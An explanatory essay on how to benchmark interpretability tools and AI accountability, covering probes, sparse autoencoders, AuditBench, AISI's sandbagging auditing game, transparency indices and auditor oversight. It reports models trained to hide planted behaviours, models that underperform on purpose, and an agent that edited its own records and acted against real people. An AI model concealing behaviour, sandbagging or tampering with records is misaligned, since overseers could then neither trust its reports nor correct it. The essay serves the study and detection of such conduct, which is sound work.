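A tester with an ordinary customer account can check whether a bank's explanations help people predict its loan screener's decisions, but cannot see how the screener arrives at a refusal. Interpretability researchers try to learn how a model reaches its decisions by examining the neural network itself. Their methods are hard to benchmark because nobody has a complete and correct description of how any large model works.

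### The parts researchers look at

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A **neuron** is a unit in one of these layers that combines the numbers it receives, using weights from training, and passes on a single number, its activation. In InceptionV1, an early image model, one neuron had a high activation for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

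Neurons like this convinced many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together, so they began to look for **features**. Each feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to one concept. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude. When they boosted it, Claude brought up the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant.

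A **probe** is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether a concept is present. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with a model of only three neurons. A researcher averages each neuron's activation on texts about cats and gets, for instance, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To score a new text, the researcher can multiply each neuron's activation by its average and add up the results. A text with activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.67, and one with 0, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.04, so the first is more likely to be about cats.

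Probes work only for concepts that somebody has thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that produces its own list of candidate features. It represents the model's activity with a few features from a long list, then rebuilds the original activity from them as exactly as it can. In the basic version, training minimises

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (total strength of the features in use)

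where λ is a number the researchers choose. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less exact reconstruction. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of readable features from a one-layer language model this way. Some labels from this line of work turned out to be too neat. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that seemed to mean "God" but might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

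A **circuit** is a group of connected neurons or features that together carry out a task. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and traced the activity behind the second line. They found that at the line break, Claude was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit".

### Checking a claim about a model's internals

Researchers can use models with planted ground truth to test interpretability methods as well as explanations. For example, ten parts of a small network might form the circuit that applies a known rule for refusing loans. If a method identifies 12 parts and eight are correct, it has found 80% of the circuit, but a third of the parts it identified are wrong.

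*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists known-answer tests as a future direction for benchmarks and finds no widely accepted standard for evaluating interpretability methods. It also treats the existence of an objectively correct explanation of a model's mechanisms as an open question.

For a real model, testers can change an internal part and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A probe result alone can't replace this test, because a probe might predict an applicant's postcode from the loan screener's internal activity with 95% accuracy even if the screener doesn't use the postcode in its recommendation. To check whether it does, a tester can run two applications that differ only in postcode, copy the activity of the supposed postcode part from one run into the other, and see whether the second recommendation changes to match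 the first. If it doesn't, either the screener doesn't use that part or other parts carry the same information.

Researchers score a circuit in a similar way, by switching off everything outside it:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything off) ÷ (full model − everything off)

Suppose the full model gets 90% of cases right, the circuit alone gets 82%, and the model with all the relevant parts switched off gets 50%. The circuit then accounts for 32 of the 40 points between the full model and the switched-off one, a score of 80%. Like removal tests for explanations, this score depends on what replaces the missing activity. It also depends on how large the circuit is allowed to be, since the whole network would score 100%.

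The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) has one set of tasks for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular intermediate result. On the second set, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

Two other benchmarks from 2025 made sparse autoencoders look less useful than many researchers had hoped. SAEBench scored more than 200 of them on eight measures. Better results on the usual technical measures, such as accurate reconstruction with few features, did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. AxBench compared interpretability methods with simple alternatives at detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. For steering, writing an instruction in the prompt worked best. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, and mentions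 the broader criticism that advanced methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

Another useful comparison is with a network that has random weights and so has learned nothing. Sparse autoencoders can score fairly well on feature readability even on such a network, so a good score alone is weak evidence that a method has found something the model learned.

The comparison with prompting is a little unfair to interpretability, because a prompt works only if the model does what the prompt asks. An auditor can't count on that when the model may be hiding something. A fairer test is to give auditors a model that is hiding something and see which tools help them find it.

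### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a benchmark for this purpose, with 56 language models. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools. These are some of the success rates:

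| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In each, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

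White-box tools helped only on some models. On the group that was easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the two groups trained most strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. In one favourable case, the agent identified a model's scepticism of AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with the best black-box tools.

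Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right clue without helping the agent. In a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. A benchmark that checked only whether a tool had found a relevant clue would have missed both problems.

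Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Each tool's overall rate comes from 896 runs, but these cover only 14 behaviours, and the main results come from variants of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the white-box tools.

### AISI's game of December 2025

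AISI's test of ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance included harmless models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and chose five benchmarks. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, scored below their real ability on at least one benchmark. The other three were harmless, though the red team gave two of them odd habits to provoke false alarms. The blue team had to identify which models were underperforming and on which benchmarks.

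It had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could read transcripts, prompt the models and inspect their activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Underperforming models detected | 1 of 2 (Oak) | 1 of 2 (Cedar) |
| Harmless models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

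A team that called all five models harmless would have been right about three. After phase one, the blue team concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

These fractions are not usable as detection rates. With one success in two, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say themselves that they cannot give statistical guarantees. The results for individual methods are more useful:

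| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and often raised false alarms |
| Prompting for better performance | Some harmless models improved more than Cedar |
| Prompting for a confession | Cedar and Oak incriminated themselves no more than harmless models |
| Probes for deception | Indicated deception in Cedar on many benchmarks, failed on Oak, and raised false alarms |
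| Probes for underperformance | About as useful as probes for deception |
| Adding noise to the model's weights | Slightly larger gains where models underperformed, but inconsistent |
| Sparse autoencoders | Some suspicious features in Cedar and Oak, but one in an unmodified model as well |
| Training on a solved example from the same benchmark | Restored full performance in Cedar and Oak, but also raised some harmless models' scores |
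| Training on an example from another benchmark | Worked on Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not on Oak, which did so on one benchmark |
| Training the model not to refuse | No improvement |

AISI tried the probes for underperformance, the noise and the sparse autoencoders only after the teams had learned the answers, so any promising results from these methods are weaker evidence than a success in the blind game.

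White-box access was valuable, but the blue team gained little from it. Its deception probes pointed to Cedar in phase one, and relying on them would have somewhat improved its predictions. The team didn't trust the probes, partly because it couldn't tell whether they had learned to detect deception or something else. A record of how often the same probes had been right on other models would have helped.

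Training was the most effective method. A single solved example was enough to bring out the hidden ability, although the blue team ran out of time to try this on the one benchmark where Oak underperformed. Training was less useful for telling the two kinds of model apart, since a harmless model called Baobab also gained 10 points on a set of science questions. This matters less to an institute that mainly wants to know what a model can do, because training corrects a low score whatever its cause. The AI Security Institute argues in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* that detection is still important, since deliberate underperformance could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

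The method is limited because it needs a correct example to train on, which may not exist for open-ended research. A model that underperforms for its own reasons might also resist training better than one prepared by a red team, or it might reveal its underperformance by reasoning about what to hide.

A reliable estimate of error rates would take many more models. To show with 95% confidence that a method wrongly flags fewer than 10% of harmless models, an institute would have to test 29 harmless models without a false alarm. At the 32 person-hours per model that AISI allowed in phase one, this would take more than 900 person-hours. AI investigators like the one in AuditBench could make this feasible, and an obvious next step would be to add harmless models to a collection as large as AuditBench's.

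### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers began searching for features because neurons seemed unreadable. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, had helped establish that view but disputed it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats' faces and car fronts share, and that many other puzzling neurons have a similar unifying idea.

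thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a second result, for the much older GPT-2 XL. In 2023 Cammarata had managed to interpret 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

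The sampling error on that 70% is about 4 points either way, but there is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still have more than one meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

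Anthropic's evidence is narrower and easier to check. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. In one model, the same neuron adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports part of Cammarata's argument, though a neuron that contributes only one concept at a time could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

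In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

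Benchmarks should therefore include plain neurons as a standard baseline. Neurons need no extra training and are the same for everyone who has the weights, whereas Astral Codex Ten notes that different teams who mapped the features of the same model reported different results. A sparse autoencoder that can't beat neurons at a given task isn't worth training for that task, and MIB had already found one such task.

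A benchmark could also score the descriptions that researchers write for neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, evaluates descriptions partly by how well they predict when a neuron will fire, and uses random directions in the network's activity for comparison. An independent benchmark should keep that comparison and have judges rate neurons and random directions without knowing which is which. If the judges found "one main job" in 60% of the random directions, finding one in 90% of neurons would be much less impressive.

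Good descriptions of single neurons wouldn't amount to an understanding of the model. If a behaviour depends on 20 neurons and each description has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 12%. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that harmless-looking neurons could do something dangerous in combination. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right, because Cammarata counted neurons with a recognisable main job, while Hilton estimated how much of the whole computation anyone can explain.

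### What an institute could require now

AISI is cautious about white-box methods. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for which the institute interviewed 25 experts, describes them as a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere, such as when people can no longer rely on a model's reasoning text. Developers are starting to use simple probes in some products. More advanced methods are experimental auditing tools and are not ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

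An institute with the legal power could already require a developer to give auditors deep access to a model, including its internal activity and the ability to train a copy, on the developer's own machines if necessary. The two methods that worked best against Cedar need this access, and outside testers often do not get it, according to the AI Security Institute. The requirement should include enough time, since 80 hours of training access were too few for five models. The evidence doesn't justify replacing black-box tests with this access, because AuditBench's best tools were black-box.

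It could also require **probe results with error rates**. A developer that relies on a probe to catch deception should report what share of known cases it catches and how often it flags harmless text, on examples unlike the probe's training data. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of 100,000 answers the probe flags 90 deceptive and 999 honest, so about one alarm in 12 is real. Such a probe may be good enough if a person or a second system reviews the alarms, but it may be useless if an alarm shuts down the service. The developer should also report how a simple classifier that uses only the text performs on the same examples.

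A rule would also be useful for any developer's claim that a model has "unlearned" how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. An institute could refuse to accept such a claim on test scores alone and ask for an examination of the weights, or for an attempt to restore the knowledge through training.

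No institute could responsibly certify that a model is understood, because there is no agreed measure of understanding and no known answer to check the claim against. Research is also moving away from full understanding as a short-term goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks fully to monitoring models for misbehaviour that they don't put into words and investigating incidents.

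An institute could certify an audit instead. It might report that a team with white-box access found 45 of 60 planted behaviours in models of the same family, raised two false alarms on 30 harmless ones, and found nothing in the model under review. An official would then know that the team might well have missed something, and roughly how often similar teams miss planted behaviours.

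## Benchmarks for accountability

Accountability is a property of organisations, so a benchmark that tests only a model cannot measure it. Two banks could use the same loan-screening model and get the same score on every test, even if one has a named manager reopen wrong refusals and compensates the applicants while the other leaves complaints unread.

It is often unclear even which organisation to examine. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that poorly specified ownership of AI systems leaves open whether the developer or the buyer should be held accountable for them.

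### Paperwork and substance

Accountability is too broad for a single score, but at least six parts of it are specific enough to check. Each can be measured by its paperwork, usually by whether a document exists, or by its substance, which is harder.

| Part | Measure of paperwork | Measure of substance |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsible party | An organisation chart with a name on it | Share of invented failures for which developer and customer name the same person |
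| Records | A policy of keeping logs | Share of staged incidents that an outsider can reconstruct |
| Disclosure | A published document | Share of its statements that internal records confirm |
| Incident reporting | A reporting procedure | Share of known incidents that the company reports, and the median delay |
| Outside audit | A signed audit report | Share of planted faults that the auditor finds, and share of findings that the company fixes |
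| Redress | A complaints form | Share of wrong decisions that the company corrects after a complaint, and the median time |

Government tools so far mostly measure paperwork. Singapore's AI Verify, for example, records what a company says about its processes.

A tester could check whether anyone is responsible for failures by describing 40 possible ones to the bank and its supplier separately, and asking each who would have to stop the system and who would pay. If their answers matched for 26 failures, the score would be 65%, and an applicant harmed by one of the other 14 might find that neither company accepts responsibility. The person named as responsible for stopping the system also needs the authority to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, notes that OpenAI's leadership can override its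 Safety Advisory Group. It was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. A tester should therefore ask when the named person last stopped a system.

A regulator could benchmark redress by re-examining 100 complaints, half about wrong refusals and half about correct ones. If all the complaints were about wrong refusals, a bank that reversed every refusal after a complaint would get a perfect score.

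Disclosure is one of the easier parts of accountability to grade. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five of these summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four passed, with the Swiss model Apertus receiving top marks, and the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. Simply counting published summaries would have scored Apertus and Phi equally, but it would have exposed the larger problem that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March 2026. The European Commission did not yet have the power to fine them.

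### Reconstructing an incident from the logs

The share of incidents that an outsider can reconstruct is probably the most useful of these measures, because reporting, audit and redress all depend on knowing what happened. An institute could measure it in five steps:

1. Stage 50 incidents in a copy of the system that has the same logging and deletion settings as the live one. In one, an employee might approve a faulty update. In another, an applicant might hide an instruction in a document.
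2. Wait three months, because complaints often arrive late.
3. Give an outside investigator a complaint about each incident and the logs the organisation would normally hand over.
4. Ask what happened, in what order, which version of the model was running, and who approved the step that did the harm.
5. Compare the answers with what the testers know they did.

The results might look like this:

| Question | Correct answers out of 50 |
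|---|---|
| What happened? | 47 |
| In what order? | 44 |
| Which version of the model was running? | 41 |
| Who approved the harmful step? | 36 |
| All four | 34 |

The score is 68%, with a 95% interval from about 54% to 79%. Of the 16 failures, 14 involve the approval, so the organisation should start by recording approvals better. The tester should count confident wrong answers separately from "cannot tell" answers, since a wrong answer could put the blame on an innocent employee.

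The three-month wait is important because an Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police reportedly went undetected for 72 days, and a company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no logs of it to show an investigator. Some of the staged incidents should also involve an agent that tampers with its records, as one agent in AISI's July incident did when it edited its earlier public activity.

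At four hours per incident, two investigators would need 400 hours in total. That is feasible for a regulator, but too much work to repeat for every update. Storing a bank's logs for longer also gives thieves more time to steal the applicants' financial data in them. The score still doesn't measure consequences, so a company could score well for its records without ever being held responsible for the harm they document.

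### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents is a poor measure of accountability. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD's separate monitor averaged more than 300 a month around the start of 2026, roughly ten times the database's rate. The totals evidently depend on what each source counts. They can also rise because more people use AI or because companies have become more honest.

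A regulator would learn more from estimating the share of a company's incidents that it reports. Suppose a company reports 30 incidents and outside researchers find 20, of which 12 are also on the company's list. The company has reported 60% of the incidents the researchers found. If this share holds for all incidents, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. The two lists contain 38 different incidents, so about 12 are on neither. The true total is probably higher, because dramatic incidents are likely to be on both lists, which makes the company's reporting look more complete than it is.

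The US government may soon revise its own arrangements. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the president's new task force will examine existing ways of reporting AI incidents. Its report is due around 1 February 2027.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere have scored AI developers on disclosure since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the latest edition, from December 2025. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on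 average.

The 13 companies' final scores averaged 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, information that would have helped outsiders judge contamination.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell 17 points in 2025. Some of the decline is real, because Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. But the researchers also kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several of the others stricter, and added four companies, which averaged 21.5. Without those companies, the 2025 average would be about 49, so their addition accounts for roughly half of the fall.

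Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers scored some of the others anyway, including Anthropic and xAI, but not Microsoft, Apple or Nvidia, which avoided a bad score by declining. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that the scores depend mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not on industry-wide incentives.

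The index is a narrow measure of accountability. Only three of its 100 indicators are in the accountability category, and they cover an oversight body, a whistleblower protection policy, and commitments to governments. A company that failed all three could still score 97. Other indicators cover incidents and outside evaluators, but the new edition dropped the one on appeals against a company's enforcement of its usage rules. Because the index measures disclosure, it also cannot show whether an oversight body has ever overruled anyone.

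An institute could nevertheless use an AI agent to keep such an index up to date fairly cheaply. For six companies, an agent searched for the same information as the human team. On average, it found information the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on eight. Experts still had to check its findings, because some looked relevant but were not.

### The AI Safety Index

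The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index relies more on judgement. It has 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence on nine companies and graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the six area grades.

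| Company | Overall | Change since winter 2025 | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | None | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Down from C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | None | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Up from D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Down from D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | None | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Down from D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Down from D | F |
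| Mistral | F (0.33) | New | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. The institute had added two indicators and a new expert since the winter edition. Its report also lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in the table but a C+ in the text. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, which is only a small part of accountability. They do cover companies' conduct as well as their written policies. The experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They had little evidence on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and some found almost nothing to evaluate. An F can therefore mean that a company behaved badly or that it disclosed too little.

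Some indicators in other areas measure agreement with a cause more than safety. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another whether it answered the institute's own survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in production.

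### Who picks, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor can verify information that goes unchecked in a scorecard, but only with enough independence and access. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some outside testers accept payment from the developers whose models they test, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Paying an auditor need not corrupt the audit, but the risk is greater when the company being audited also chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a remedy on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was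 higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

This is encouraging for AI audits, but measuring a chimney's emissions a second time is much easier than repeating a judgement about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Repeat checks would work best where the correct answer is already known, as with planted faults and staged incidents.

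Access is as important as independence. An auditor who may talk only to selected staff, or read only the files the company picks, cannot say much about the rest. The contract should let the auditor choose the sample, interview employees in private and publish at least a summary without the company's approval. Timing matters too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use, so their audit could not have prevented harm during that period.

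An institute could test auditing firms by giving each one the same set of records, with 30 planted faults and some clean files. If one firm found 24 faults and another found 15, the gap would be more than twice its standard error. The clean files would reveal a firm that scored well by flagging everything.

### The White House Accord

The accord that technology leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 makes outside audit a public commitment. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with six signatory companies, although RedState had reported eight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the same number for the deadlines that followed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The White House set out these deadlines on 3 December, as reported in CNA's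 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Deadline | What the companies should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord |

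The timing is awkward because the auditors will start up to a month before the companies must have any standards to check, and the board committees may have to judge compliance on the day the standards are due. The companies will also write those standards themselves.

According to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Such an audit would catch an agent that broke into another company's network against instructions, but it might miss a system for screening loan applicants that worked as intended and treated some of them unfairly.

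The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' implementation. Outsiders could do some of this monitoring in February by asking each company who its auditor is, what the auditor was allowed to see and whether the auditor may publish its findings. A company that refused to answer would have met the deadline only formally.

The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' promise to meet regularly to set standards may also raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A government body that chaired the meetings and published the results might reduce this concern.

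### Licences, a clearinghouse and accreditation

Some American states already go further than the accord. Illinois requires safety audits, and in October California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would include independent third-party evaluation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is the draft bill under which the American centre would license auditors. It puts independent verification in the same subtitle as transparency and whistleblower protections. This is sensible because employees may know about problems that an auditor never sees. Transformer points out that frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. An audit could still put pressure on a developer if customers and insurers could read it.

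The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system closer to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The memo compares this with financial audits of public companies, but the clearinghouse would be stricter, because American public companies choose and pay their own auditors.

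The clearinghouse's main weakness is that companies could decline to join. Developers that expected bad results would have the most reason to stay out, unless large customers refused to buy from nonmembers. Politics could also interfere. According to the memo, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A clearinghouse under government oversight would face some of the same pressure.

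Britain has treated auditing partly as an industry to develop. The government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, its term for testing and auditing by outside firms, came with an £11 million innovation fund. The government estimated that the industry, which now adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. Ministers would first have to widen AISI's remit.

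Certification would make it easier for buyers to find a competent firm. But if it covered only procedures and qualifications, it would not show whether a firm can find faults, so the requirements should include a blind test with planted faults. AISI would also have a conflict of interest if it had to help British firms win contracts while deciding which of them were good enough.

### Institutes as checkers of auditors

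An institute is a good candidate for checking auditors because it doesn't depend on fees from auditors or developers, has tested models from several companies, and can keep planted faults secret. It would need to repeat only some of the audits. Suppose the six signatories each released four models a year, and five of the 24 audits missed something serious. An institute that repeated five audits at random would have a 73% chance of including at least one of the bad ones. The auditors would not know which audits it would repeat, so they would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

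Critics fear that voluntary audits will replace public testing. None of the accord's safeguards involves a government tester, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted private evaluators whose access the companies can limit. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that letting companies police their own models without a clear role for the government weakens independent checks. A government that wanted to save money could cite private audits to justify cutting its institute's budget.

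This objection is strong against an institute that only reads auditors' reports. To repeat an audit, an institute's staff need access to the same models and recent testing experience, which they would soon lose if they stopped running their own tests. The two roles therefore support each other, but only if the law or the access agreements guarantee the institute the same access as the auditor. Neither AISI nor CAISI has such a guarantee today.

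### Holding the institutes to the same measures

The institutes would score unevenly on the measures in the first table. CAISI would score poorly on having a named responsible party, because it has only an acting director, who also runs its parent body, NIST. On disclosure, AISI publishes evaluations of named American models, but in June the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments and seems to have made exceptions only for Chinese models.

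The government has also not published the rules for its own reviews. In a coalition letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Outsiders cannot check whether officials followed the framework if they cannot read it.

AISI did fairly well on incident reporting, since it published its account of the July incident within about five weeks, but its own staff reconstructed what the agents had done. In a stricter test, another member of the Network would examine the logs of all 122 runs to see whether it found the same 19 actions against real people and organisations. Each institute could also have another member repeat a random sample of its evaluations every year, with secret material removed where necessary.

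Redress is the hardest measure to apply, because an institute's mistakes can harm a developer as well as the public. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, it did not detail its security concern, according to Anthropic, so the company had little to contest. The centre did not make that decision, but a wrong test result could do similar damage. A developer should be able to see the evidence against its model and ask a second institute to repeat the test. The share of disputed findings that the second test confirms would be a useful measure of the first institute's work.
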